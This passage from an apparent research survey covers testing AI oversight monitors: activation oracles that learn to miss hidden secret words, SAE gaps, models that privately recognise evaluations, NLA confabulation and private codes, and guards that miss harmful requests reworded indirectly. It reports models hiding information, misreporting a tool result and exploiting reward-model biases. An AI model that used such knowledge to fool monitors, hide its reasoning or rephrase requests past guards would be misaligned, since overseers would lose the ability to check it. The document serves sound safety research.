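*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a test for detecting oracles that merely recover the input text. The test compares an oracle's answers about activations taken from identical tokens that follow different earlier text, and checks whether those answers differ meaningfully. The tokens alone cannot reveal the difference, so an oracle that gives the same answer for both has missed something specific to the activation. Other tests in the set require the oracle to report the numbers in an arithmetic problem, or a gap in a question that the model itself failed to detect.

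### Oracles that learn to leave a concept out

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on a model's own activations can make the oracle miss the concept that the model is hiding, although one might expect such training to help it read the model better.

Bersia and Gaintseva fine-tuned 20 copies of the open model Qwen3-8B to play a guessing game with one of five secret words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. Some copies gave clues without saying the word, while others refused to help. They trained half the copies only on the game and the other half on ordinary conversations as well. They then trained one oracle on each copy's activations and another on the original model's. They asked every oracle to name the secret word from activations collected while the copies gave hints, refused, wrote neutral text, thought about the word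 or answered unrelated questions.

These are the average results for copies that gave clues and had trained on the game alone:

| Source of the oracle's training activations | Exact word | Exact word or close associate |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94% | 99% |
| Copy with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| Copy with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

Copies that refused to help were harder for every oracle to read. The differences were also smaller, and training on the same secret word still gave no reliable advantage.

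The blind spot was specific to the word rather than the model. When a copy hid both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on a leaf model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one. An oracle trained on a moon model did the reverse.

Bersia and Gaintseva examined the oracle's activations to find the cause. A linear probe at layer 33 identified the secret word far more often than the 20% expected by chance, so the information had entered the oracle. But when they applied the oracle's output head to the same activations, the word often ranked poorly, and its ranking got worse towards the last layers. Removing the oracle's fine-tuning from layers 18–23 restored the word's probability the most, while removing it from the early layers did not help. The oracle had therefore learned not to report a concept that its activations contained.

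The separate probes on the game-playing copies are weaker evidence than the base oracle's success. The probes were almost perfectly accurate, but examples from the same copy appeared in both the training and the test data, so a probe could have learned to recognise the copy instead of the concept. The base oracle named the word without having been trained on activations from any of the copies.

The experiments do not show why training has this effect. One plausible explanation is that the secret word leaves a trace in every training activation but is rarely the answer to a training question, so the oracle learns to ignore it. The obvious precaution is to train the oracle on the model from before the suspect fine-tuning, as Karvonen and colleagues do. This is impossible if the model learned the hidden content during its original training.

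How common such blind spots are is unclear. The study used one model family and five words, and its main result comes from copies trained only on the game, which probably leaves an unusually strong trace. When Karvonen and colleagues mixed 90% ordinary conversation into the training of their secret-keeping models, their oracle found the word only 21% of the time. Training on a model's own activations also does not always hide its secrets. The NLA for the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploited reward-model biases began as a copy of that model, and its output still named the bias.

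### Concepts missing from the monitor's vocabulary

A monitor can also omit a concept because it has no entry for that concept. In 2024, researchers looked for such gaps in the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet. They gave the model phrases such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five most active features at the last token. A person then judged whether any of these features had a description that specifically identified the concept. Claude could list every London borough, but the largest SAE, with 34 million features, had features for only about 60% of them.

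Common concepts were much more likely to have their own feature. A concept had about a 50% chance of having one when its frequency in the training text was slightly below 1/N, where N is the number of features in use (about 12 million in the largest SAE). By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with about a billion features in use for the same chance.

An SAE can retain a concept without having a dedicated feature for it. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York State" can together identify New York City. An evaluator can check whether the SAE has retained a concept by fitting a probe to its entries. If the probe detects the concept, the SAE contains it, even though no single label names it. If a probe fails on the entries but succeeds on the original activation, the SAE has probably dropped the concept.

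Rarity causes the same problem in SAEs for image models. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), purple underparts were so rare in a collection of bird photographs that the SAE learned no feature for them, and none of the four images retrieved for that concept showed them. The study also subtracts the score of an untrained SAE from its matching scores, because a larger dictionary matches more concepts even without training.

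Changing an SAE's training data can help it capture information it would otherwise miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe an earlier audit of the Claude model with the hidden reward-model bias. Automated auditors succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including invented documents about the bias, but failed with one trained without those documents. But an overseer who already knew which documents to include would hardly need the SAE to discover the problem.

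The J-lens has a similar gap, because it works on single tokens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* warns that a plan may not appear clearly in the J-lens if its key concept has no single-token name. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, give an example in which a model must infer "black hole" before it can answer "event horizon". The J-lens ranked "black" eighth, but that token would fit "black coffee" equally well.

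Their extension, Concept Lens, looks for the complete phrase in three steps:

1. It takes tokens from the J-lens ranking as possible first words, and has the model complete each one with the original text in view.
2. It places each resulting phrase in a fixed prompt that tells the model to remember it and continues with an unrelated sentence about Paris. A weighted average of the activations over that sentence, after subtracting what is usual at each position, gives a vector for the phrase.
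3. It converts the vector to the layer being read and scores how closely its direction agrees with the original activation. Phrases and single tokens then compete in one ranking.

To check the vectors, Gong and colleagues split 500 single-token words in two, such as "airport" into "air" and "port". The vector for the two halves identified the J-lens direction of the whole word in at least 98% of cases. They then tested the complete method on five models, using 2,400 fill-in-the-blank questions that gave only indirect clues to an intermediate concept. Concept Lens placed the right concept among the top ten entries for 36.6% of questions when it started from the J-lens, and 54.5% when it started from a related method called the R-lens. The figure for Template Lens, an earlier extension that needs a list of concepts in advance, was 21.7%. All these figures count a success at any of the middle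 layers examined, which is a generous standard.

Most failures occurred because the search for candidate phrases missed the correct one. When the researchers added the correct phrase to the candidates, it reached the top ten for 80–99% of questions, compared with 23–62% for the full method, depending on the model and lens. An overseer with a specific worry can therefore add a phrase such as "hide the error" and expect a much better reading. But phrases added by hand, like a fixed list, cover only what someone thought to include.

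The method can also reveal a judgement that is missing from the model's answer. Gong and colleagues gave a model two versions of a logic puzzle, one of them contradictory. The model answered "Noor is the youngest" to both, but Concept Lens showed "contradiction between the statements" for the contradictory version.

### Testing for a belief that nobody can observe

The tests so far depend on knowing what the activation holds. We don't know this for an unspoken belief, such as a model's suspicion that it is being tested, and the model's own statements are a poor substitute. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites UK AI Security Institute figures for two Claude models. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being evaluated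 in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

Asking the model afterwards what it believed is also an unreliable measure. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the model can draw new inferences from the whole conversation when it answers, and that a deceptive model might lie. They instead changed conditions that should affect the belief and checked whether their NLA's readings changed in the expected direction.

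For each transcript, they sampled 50 random tokens from the model's responses and had another model grade the NLA's description of each activation. One description that showed awareness of a test was enough to flag the transcript. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions. They then made three comparisons:

- **Evaluation against deployment.** The readings were higher on most of the evaluations than on ordinary coding traffic.
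- **Steering.** The researchers built a vector from the difference between activations on a prompt announcing a test and on a matched control prompt. Adding the vector raised the readings on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered them.
- **Realism edits.** Claude rewrote the user prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests, for example by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone in a laboratory. None of the readings rose, but several of the drops were within the noise.

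The comparison with deployment is the easiest to explain away, because evaluations have recognisable formats. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in work on 37 open models, the ability to detect evaluations largely tracked the benchmark's format. When an NLA description names a benchmark, the model may therefore have recognised the format without suspecting anything about the developers' purpose. The NLA also responds when the researchers steer the model by adding the relevant direction, but this changes the activations that the NLA reads, so some response would be likely even if the model's belief stayed the same. The realism edits are the best of the three controls because they keep the underlying task and change its presentation, but their results were the least clear.

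The procedure also misses awareness in long transcripts. If 1% of tokens carried a detectable sign of it, and the tokens were independent, a sample of 50 would include at least one such token only 39% of the time:

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.39

The NLA seems to have missed information on the blackmail evaluation, where the model sometimes said that it suspected a test. These statements offered a rare way to check the NLA, and it flagged fewer transcripts than contained such a statement. Sampling explains only part of the gap, because even descriptions of tokens next to the statements failed to mention a test. The researchers therefore recommend using the NLA's readings only to compare conditions.

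### Training a model to mark what it recognises

To have a known answer to test against, Donnelly and colleagues built a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have the property under study. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing the X100 series, a family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training on edited transcripts removed most discussion of evaluations and of the symbol from the model's reasoning, but kept the symbol in its answers.

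How often the model added the symbol depended strongly on what it was told about its situation. With a system prompt that identified it as an X100 model, it added the symbol to 5% of its answers on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. When the prompt also announced an evaluation, the rate rose to 94%. When the prompt said there was no evaluation, the rate fell below 1% on every benchmark where this was tested.

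The symbol captures only some kinds of suspicion. It tended to appear on prompts where the original model remarked that a question looked like a test item (a rank correlation of 0.42), but not where the original model suspected that the user was trying to evaluate it (−0.09). On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the symbol appeared at a rate of 99.7% when the prompt didn't announce an evaluation. On two tests in which the model acts as an agent, the rate stayed below 7% even when the prompt did announce one, so the symbol is of little use for studying agents.

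The researchers then checked whether three kinds of monitor could predict the symbol from activations recorded before the model produced it. They built every monitor on the original model, so none could have learned what the symbol meant. These are the AUROC values for the best version of each, just before the model began its reasoning:

| Benchmark | Linear probe | J-lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
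| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench (harmful requests with added test cues) | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Triggers (agent tasks with hints of a test) | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and even these figures overstate the monitors' performance. The researchers tried ten probes, 22 ways of scoring the J-lens and 18 oracle readings, and the table shows only the best of each. On BBH, every prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.97. Without BBH, the medians fall to 0.53, 0.66 and 0.56.

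The oracle's training also contributed little. Given the same choice of readings, the original model without that training reached a median of 0.58 when it received the activations directly.

One of the probe directions worked much better for steering the model than for reading it. Steering along it towards "evaluation" raised the rate of the symbol on HarmBench from 5% to 41%. As a detector, it had a median AUROC of 0.49, which is about chance. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence that an overseer can use the same direction to identify which individual prompts the model has recognised as tests.

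This result does not contradict the findings for NLAs, which Donnelly and colleagues did not test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared rates between groups of transcripts, and a noisy monitor can detect a difference between groups even if it is often wrong about individual cases. An overseer deciding whether to trust a particular test result needs the monitor to be right about that case.

The low scores could mean that the activations lacked the information or that the monitors failed to report it. The model may not yet have recognised the test just before its reasoning starts, in which case no monitor could read the recognition from that position. Later positions did not generally help, but the extra training may also have changed how the model represents evaluations, which would disadvantage monitors built on the original model. Fitting a new probe to the symbol and testing it on held-out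 benchmarks would show how much of the missing information the activations contained.

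## Testing whether the monitor's statements are true

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) can write a description that rebuilds an activation well but contains false statements, which researchers call confabulations. This can happen because training compares only vectors. If two descriptions lead to the same vector, the verbaliser earns the same reward for both, even if one is true and the other false. In one example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the input was about Korean historical records, and the description named a source, *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the input never mentioned. The name fits the subject, so it may well have helped the reconstruction.

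### How often NLAs confabulate

Claims about the input text are the easiest to check, because anyone can compare them with the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract checkable claims from the Opus 4.6 NLA's descriptions and judge each one. Zhang and Turner (2026) report in *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?* that 64% of these claims about the text's theme held up, compared with 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details such as quotations. Most of the false claims were at least related to the text.

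*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. A judge model split each description into single claims and compared them with the text up to the point of the activation. The text contradicted or failed to support 76–93% of the claims. This overstates the share of falsehoods, since a correct statement about what the model was about to write would also count as unsupported. The descriptions were still informative, since a model given only a description picked the text's real continuation from ten candidates 97–99% of the time.

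Three studies found that normal training did not reduce confabulation in NLAs. In the Claude NLAs, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models, an index of unsupported claims and writing defects rose along with the fraction of variance explained (FVE), with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96. Zhang and Turner trained an NLA on Qwen2.5-7B and found that the share of plausible claims fell from 21% after the supervised warm-up to 7.6% at the end of reinforcement learning. The studies used different models and judges, so their rates are not comparable.

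Zhang and Turner also tested whether an NLA needs true descriptions. For the warm-up, they asked Claude to write false descriptions instead of its best guesses. Before reinforcement learning, the resulting NLA had an FVE of 0.33, compared with 0.61 for the normal one. Afterward, it reached 0.68, compared with 0.70, even though only 0.7% of its claims were plausible, a tenth of the normal NLA's rate.

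They suggest two explanations. First, Claude usually quoted the last token correctly even when told to say only false things, and a few true words may be enough for the reconstructor. An NLA trained on only the final paragraph of each normal description, which describes the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. Second, the false claims may vary with the text in a pattern that the reconstructor can learn.

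Another of their experiments fits the second explanation. They added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every warm-up description, and reinforcement learning removed it within the first 100 of about 780 steps. A sentence that is the same for every activation wastes space in a description limited to 150 tokens, whereas a false statement that changes with the activation can be useful, so training does not favor removing it. These experiments used one small model and a fifth of Anthropic's usual number of documents.

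Activation oracles also confabulate. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked one to explain a model's answer to a question about bypassing electronic locks, it made up a reason involving memorable brand names. They found such errors harder to recognise than an NLA's, because an oracle can base a plausible answer on the question it is asked.

### Which claims to trust

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading NLA descriptions for their themes and giving more weight to a specific claim if it recurs at several tokens. They tested the second recommendation by running the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text. Claims about the final token that also appeared at earlier positions were more likely to be true.

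They applied these rules when Opus 4.6 misreported a tool's output. The correct answer to an arithmetic problem was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on it. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model misreported the result, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. A separate method, which traces how SAE features contribute to an output, confirmed that the model had computed the answer in advance.

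Repetition is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources, because neighbouring activations share much of their content and the same verbaliser describes them all, so a systematic error would also recur. The preference for themes also suits safety work poorly, since the important claim there is often specific, such as what the model intends to do with a file.

The reconstructor might also help check whether claims are true. When the researchers deleted single claims from descriptions, removing true claims damaged the reconstruction more, on average, than removing false ones. The results were too noisy to judge individual claims.

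### Reversing one claim at a time

Dingeto developed a more precise audit, which reverses a claim instead of deleting it:

1. Generate a description z of an activation and compute its normalised similarity r(z), which is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect reconstruction.
2. Have a language model pick out the specific claims in the description.
3. Change one claim to a false alternative and leave everything else as it was.
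4. Run the reconstructor on the edited description and calculate the drop, r(z) − r(z with the claim reversed).
5. Call the claim grounded if the drop exceeds a chosen threshold.

The edits also need checking. One model that Dingeto tried as an editor changed only the intended claim in 68.4% of cases. Most of its other edits also rewrote surrounding material, which made about seven times as many claims look grounded. Dingeto therefore used a different model, whose edits were valid 99.3% of the time, and filtered out the invalid ones.

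The audit covered 1,517 claims by the released Qwen-2.5-7B NLA, whose normalised similarity was 0.84:

| Threshold for the drop | Claims grounded | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4.2% | 3.2–5.2% |
| 0.05 | 2.1% | 1.5–2.9% |
| 0.10 | 1.6% | 1.0–2.2% |

Noise alone rarely produced a change as large as the lowest threshold. Dingeto calls the figure of about 2% a lower bound because the reconstruction score is not very sensitive. In a control, the score identified a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the audit missed claims at the same rate, the share grounded at the middle threshold would be about 7.5%. This is only a rough guide, because the control was a different kind of test, but most specific claims would still be ungrounded. The audit can also miss a grounded claim if the rest of the description implies it.

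The score depended mainly on the description's general meaning. Paraphrasing lowered the similarity from 0.84 to 0.75, while masking the content words lowered it to 0.04. An overseer can therefore infer from a high score that the description is about the right subject, but not that its details are right.

Whether a claim is grounded doesn't settle whether it's true, because the audit tests only whether the reconstruction depends on the claim. Dingeto also found a version that takes less compute and needs no editor. Masking the claim's words and recomputing the score gave almost the same classification (an AUROC of 0.997).

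### Choosing between a true account and a false one

In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï argues that a natural language autoencoder (NLA) is trained for a different task from the one oversight requires. It is trained to produce descriptions from which the original activation can be reconstructed. An overseer has to decide which of several accounts of that activation is true, and training never requires the NLA to rule any of them out.

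Denamganaï tested this by comparing descriptions from a released Qwen2.5-7B NLA with rival accounts. The NLA described one activation near the end of each of 40 real conversations, and each description had up to eight rivals. The NLA's own reconstructor, used in place of a human overseer, turned each account into a vector, and the account whose vector was closest in direction to the real activation won. This should favour the NLA, because a human overseer never sees the activation.

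The original description won all 320 comparisons against descriptions of other conversations. Denamganaï then had another model write versions of the original that changed a single claim, for example from "trademark" to "copyright" in a conversation about trademark compliance. A judge model discarded versions that still meant essentially the same thing. The original won only 60.2% of comparisons against the remaining versions, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points over 35 conversations. The 95% interval runs from 47% to 73%, so it includes the 50% expected by chance.

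Changing one claim in the description increased the angle between the reconstruction and the real activation by an average of 0.06 degrees. A light paraphrase that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees, and substituting a description from another conversation increased it by 23.86 degrees. The reconstructor was therefore more sensitive to harmless rewording than to a changed claim.

The test covers one released NLA and only facts that the transcript settles, so it doesn't show how well an NLA can distinguish true claims about a model's plans or intentions from false ones. It also assumes that the original description is true, which is doubtful. When Lek and colleagues tested the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA, 93% of its claims were unsupported or contradicted. If the claim that the rewriter changed was already false, neither version was right, and there was no reason to expect the original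 to score higher. The 60.2% may therefore understate how well the reconstructor recognises true claims.

### Private codes

A verbaliser and reconstructor that are trained together can develop a private code, in which false wording carries information that only the pair can use. Suppose the verbaliser always writes "market" when the activation represents a forest. The reconstructor can learn to rebuild the forest activation from "market", and the pair will score well even though the text misleads human readers.

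Dingeto found such codes in synthetic stories. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass, and the activation came from a point before the story said what she did next. The NLA's description had a normalised similarity of 0.94, but most of it was wrong:

| Stated word | True? | Drop when reversed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | Yes | 0.01 | True but ungrounded |
| market | No | 0.10 | Grounded and false |
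| mirror | No | 0.11 | Grounded and false |
| paint | No | 0.14 | Grounded and false |
| shell | No | 0.00 | Ungrounded and false |

The activation could not have contained information about Mia's next activity, yet "paint" mattered more to the reconstruction than any other word. The pair was apparently using the word to transmit other information.

A false claim can be grounded without being a code, because naming the wrong king from the right dynasty might help any reconstructor. Dingeto therefore repeated the audit with an independent reconstructor that had never seen the pair's descriptions. For the slots with codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims stayed grounded. If the independent reconstructor had been worse overall, fewer true claims would have been grounded too. All five standard training runs produced codes.

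Two studies reworded the descriptions written by NLAs trained on full-sized language models and found little sign of codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Denamganaï, who had expected to find a private dialect, had an outside model rewrite the descriptions. A rewrite typically moved the reconstruction only 2.1% of the way toward the one produced from another conversation's description, while shuffling the words moved it 15.2%. About 5% of the rewrites moved it more than 25%, and nothing in their text showed which ones would.

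These results conflict less than they seem to, because paraphrasing a claim preserves its content. In the story about Mia, a paraphrase or French translation would still put her at a market, so the code would survive. Rewording therefore detects only codes in the choice or order of words. Finding a code in false content requires the claim-reversal audit and an independent reconstructor.

The audit of the released Qwen NLA provides some evidence against such codes. If individual false details often served as codes, reversing them would have lowered the score, but at most 4.2% of claims had a measurable effect. The audit could still have missed codes spread across several claims. The synthetic stories, which drew on a few dozen words in fixed templates, probably also made codes easier to learn.

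Anurin's work, summarised by Denamganaï, comes closest to an independent-reconstructor test on released NLAs. One model's reconstructor could use descriptions written by another model's verbaliser, though this lost the equivalent of 20–60% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. Much of the descriptions' content is therefore not private to a verbaliser and its own reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still think that enough further training would probably lead to hidden codes.

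### Identifying an activation without explaining it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, the philosophers Šekrst and Geld argue that accurate reconstruction would not show what an activation does, even if every claim about the input were true. For example, a description might identify a state by the words it is active on, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and then characterise its role as the model deciding to soften bad news.

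If the first part already contains everything the reconstructor needs, deleting the second part would not change the score. Replacing the second part with a false account, for example that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would affect the score only as far as the new words changed the rebuilt vector. The score therefore doesn't measure whether the account is true.

Šekrst and Geld interpret Anthropic's deletion experiment in the same way. Removing false claims related to the text damaged the reconstruction more than removing unrelated false claims. One would expect this if the reconstructor responds to how close a claim's wording is to the right subject. True claims would then help the reconstruction most simply because they are usually closest. All the deleted claims were about the input text, so the experiment provides no evidence about claims that describe the model's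 reasoning.

Editing a description can change what the model does. When Opus 4.6 was planning to end a couplet with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit-related words in the NLA's description to mouse-related ones. They rebuilt a vector from each version and added the difference to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead. In another case, the user had asked for an odd number, but the model was giving even ones because its prompt rewarded them. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description produced a vector that made the model choose odd numbers more often.

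Šekrst and Geld accept that these edits change something that affects behaviour. But they argue that the state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, and that all three might respond to the edit in the same way. This is a fair objection to calling the state a belief. The experiments still test more than reconstruction, since a description unrelated to the model's choice would probably have failed them.

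Their own proposal builds on this method. An evaluator edits the clause about the state's role, then rebuilds the vector from both the original and edited versions. If the two vectors match, the evaluator marks the clause as unverified. If they differ, the evaluator steers the model with the difference between them and checks whether its behaviour changes as the clause predicts. They also want reports to separate identifying claims from characterising ones, and to state the error rate on claims that can be checked. They would treat that rate as the minimum error rate for claims about the model's reasoning.

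Šekrst and Geld point out that independent checks are hardest to find for hidden goals and strategic deception, where overseers need them most. Steering helps somewhat because it requires only a prediction about behaviour, not access to the model's true beliefs, but it can't distinguish between two accounts that predict the same behaviour.

### Training for truer statements

Some direct remedies for false statements have failed. When Dingeto rewarded a verbaliser for grounded clauses, the verbaliser learned to merge and rearrange sentences, which raised the reward without making more individual claims grounded. Using a separate truth judge to choose the best of five descriptions lowered the share of false claims only from 74.7% to 68.8%, because nearly all the candidates were inaccurate. Training the model under study to bring its activations closer to their reconstructions removed information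 that probes could previously read.

Lek and colleagues changed the reward instead. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and a description correctly says that it is horizontal. The average of left and right is zero, so the reconstructor's best single guess is zero, the same as it would be without the description. The usual reward therefore doesn't increase, even though the description is true and useful.

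The Flow-NLA method adds random noise to the activation and trains the reconstructor to remove it using the verbaliser's description. For example, if the noisy vector could have come from either "up" or "right", a description of the original as horizontal identifies it as "right". The verbaliser's reward measures how much its description helps the reconstructor across many levels of noise.

| Model | Claims unsupported or contradicted, standard NLA | Claims unsupported or contradicted, Flow-NLA | Writing defects per description, standard NLA | Writing defects per description, Flow-NLA |
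|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 1.63 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 1.38 | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 1.50 | 0.75 |

The descriptions remained about as useful for identifying properties of the text. However, most claims still lacked support. The rate of unsupported claims stayed near or below its level after the warm-up, so the method mainly prevents training from making the problem worse. The comparison relies on automated judges, and other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap. The new reward also doesn't require claims to be true.

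Denamganaï proposes adding rival accounts to training, so that the NLA earns a reward for descriptions that distinguish true claims from false ones. Nobody has yet reported results for this.

RECAP, Dingeto's method for keeping chosen content decodable, trains the model under study instead of the tools that read it. It adds the errors of its linear predictors to the model's training loss:

total loss = language-modelling loss + w × predictor loss

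Here, w sets how much the predictors matter. In the synthetic stories, RECAP raised the language-modelling loss by only 0.001 nats (the usual unit of that loss), and the private codes disappeared in all five runs. On Pythia-160M, keeping 64 words decodable raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, which was indistinguishable from zero, while keeping 512 words decodable raised it by 0.14–0.20 nats. RECAP did not eliminate grounded false claims in that model.

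RECAP's main benefit is that a separate probe can check the NLA's statements. On Pythia-160M, such a probe ranked true claims above false ones with an AUROC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 without RECAP. Dingeto then simulated an attacker who replaced a true word in a description with the false word that kept the reconstruction score highest. The score fell by only 0.022, compared with 0.173 for a random false word, so it was a poor way to detect the substitution. The probe still detected the false words with an AUROC of 0.952 on the RECAP model, but was near chance (0.508) on the ordinary model.

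This protection covers only the chosen content, and the probe had no advantage on words that RECAP had not trained the model to keep decodable. Developers must therefore decide in advance what to check, and they can't add RECAP to a model without training it further. Decodable content also doesn't necessarily affect behaviour. When Dingeto replaced it in the activation, the model's behaviour barely changed.

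## Testing the monitor on the cases that matter

To test whether a monitor catches dangerous behaviour, an evaluator needs dangerous cases, harmless cases and a rule for when the monitor flags a case, usually a threshold on its score. Recall is the share of dangerous cases the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags.

Lowering a monitor's threshold raises both its recall and its false-positive rate, so recall means little unless the false-positive rate is reported with it. That rate has to be low because harmless conversations vastly outnumber dangerous ones. Suppose 100 conversations in a million are dangerous. A monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags 90 of them along with about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. AUROC can hide this problem because it averages over all thresholds, including many that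 produce too many false alarms to be practical.

### Recall on the requests a model would answer

Many safety tests measure recall on a list of harmful requests, but a model refuses most such requests without any help from the monitor. Suppose an evaluator sends a model 1,000 harmful requests:

| Model's response | Requests | Flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 900 | 880 | 97.8% |
| Answers | 100 | 40 | 40% |
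| All | 1,000 | 920 | 92% |

The monitor's recall is 92% overall but only 40% on the requests where a miss leads to a harmful answer.

In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) measured this conditional recall for seven monitors. The study took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks and used an indirect, a direct and a blunt version of each request. A model did the rewriting. In the example it was given, the blunt version demands a foolproof plan to rob an old woman, while the indirect one asks how a character in a story might take advantage of an elderly neighbour. Two judge models checked that all three versions requested the same thing.

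Karne then sampled eight responses to each version from Gemma-4-31B-IT and counted a request as answered if at least one response complied. Gemma answered 12 of the 647 blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. It refused the blunt version of 344 requests but answered a softer version. For 297 of these, two automated graders both rated at least one answer harmful when judging it against the original request, so Gemma was usually not just answering a milder question.

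Four of the monitors were text guards, which are classifiers that read only the request. Two were probes on Gemma's activations. The last, Latent Guard, compares an activation with the average for 100 harmful prompts and the average for 100 harmless ones. Karne set each threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts. These are the results for indirect wording, with a last column that counts misses among the 344 requests at a wording Gemma answered:

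| Monitor | Recall, refused | Recall, answered | Missed of the 344 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (text) | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard (text) | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard (text) | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (text) | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard (activations) | 66% | 24% | 261 |

The three monitors that read activations had the highest recall on refused requests, but on answered requests they did worse than every text guard except Llama Guard 3. The linear probe's AUROC of 0.91 on the indirect requests does not show this weakness.

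One possible explanation is that the model answers milder requests and the monitors rightly flag the more serious ones. Karne found that the text guards, taken together, caught refused requests 1.13 to 1.88 times as often as answered ones in all eight categories of harm. Severity could still differ within a category, so the 344 requests in which only the wording changed are better evidence. On a second model, Qwen3-32B, three of the four guards again caught refused indirect requests more often than answered ones, while gpt-oss-safeguard caught both about equally.

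Karne's definition of "answered" includes requests that Gemma refused seven times out of eight. That definition makes sense if an attacker can keep trying. To estimate harm from ordinary traffic, an evaluator could instead weight each request by the share of responses that complied.

### Why the model and its monitors miss the same requests

Karne measured how strongly Gemma's activations represented each request as harmful, in standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. Requests that Gemma refused averaged 3.1 to 4.9, depending on the wording, and those it answered averaged 1.2 to 1.5. Latent Guard's threshold was 2.1, between the two groups. A monitor that relies on the model's own representation of harm therefore tends to miss the harmful requests that the model answers. This looks like a storage gap, although information about harm could exist in directions that Karne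 did not examine.

The text guards have a similar weakness. Karne computed the average change in Qwen3Guard's activations when wording goes from indirect to blunt, then added it to the guard's activations on indirect requests that Gemma had answered. The share flagged rose from 26% to 100%, although the text was unchanged. A random change of the same size had no effect. A change computed in the same way from harmless requests raised the share to 96%, so the guard was responding largely to bluntness itself.

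Combining monitors helped little because they tended to miss the same requests. The best pair, which flagged a prompt when either monitor did, reduced the misses among the 344 requests from 153 to 108 but raised the false-positive rate to 1.8%. At that rate, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116. When Karne held the false-positive rate at 1%, all seven monitors together missed 184, more than the best one alone.

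Retraining worked better. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on all three versions of 450 harmful requests and tested it on the rest. Recall on the indirect requests that Gemma answered rose from 24% to 98%, but the guard now flagged 16% of harmless requests with indirect wording. Adding harmless requests in all three wordings to the training data reduced this to 1.1% but also lowered recall to 89%.

The retrained guard also flagged 9.4% of harmless questions containing violent words, such as how to kill a computer process, up from 0.4% before retraining. Further training on harmless requests with such words, along with a penalty for changing the guard's scores on harmless text, roughly halved this rate but also reduced recall on requests that use persuasion from 36% to 23%. Karne did not retrain any monitor that reads activations, so nobody knows whether the same remedy works for probes.

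All the requests in the study were single messages in English, and the danger came from the user, but the same principle applies when it comes from the model. Evaluators testing a sabotage monitor should report recall separately for episodes in which the model carried out sabotage, since episodes in which it considered sabotage but decided against it may be easier to detect.

### Measuring what activations add to outputs

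A monitor that reads activations costs more effort to build than one that reads outputs, and is worth having only if it catches something the outputs don't reveal. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, tested this for one property, how badly the model predicts each token. The model's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to its top choice, already provides much of this information. The question is whether a probe on a middle layer adds anything:

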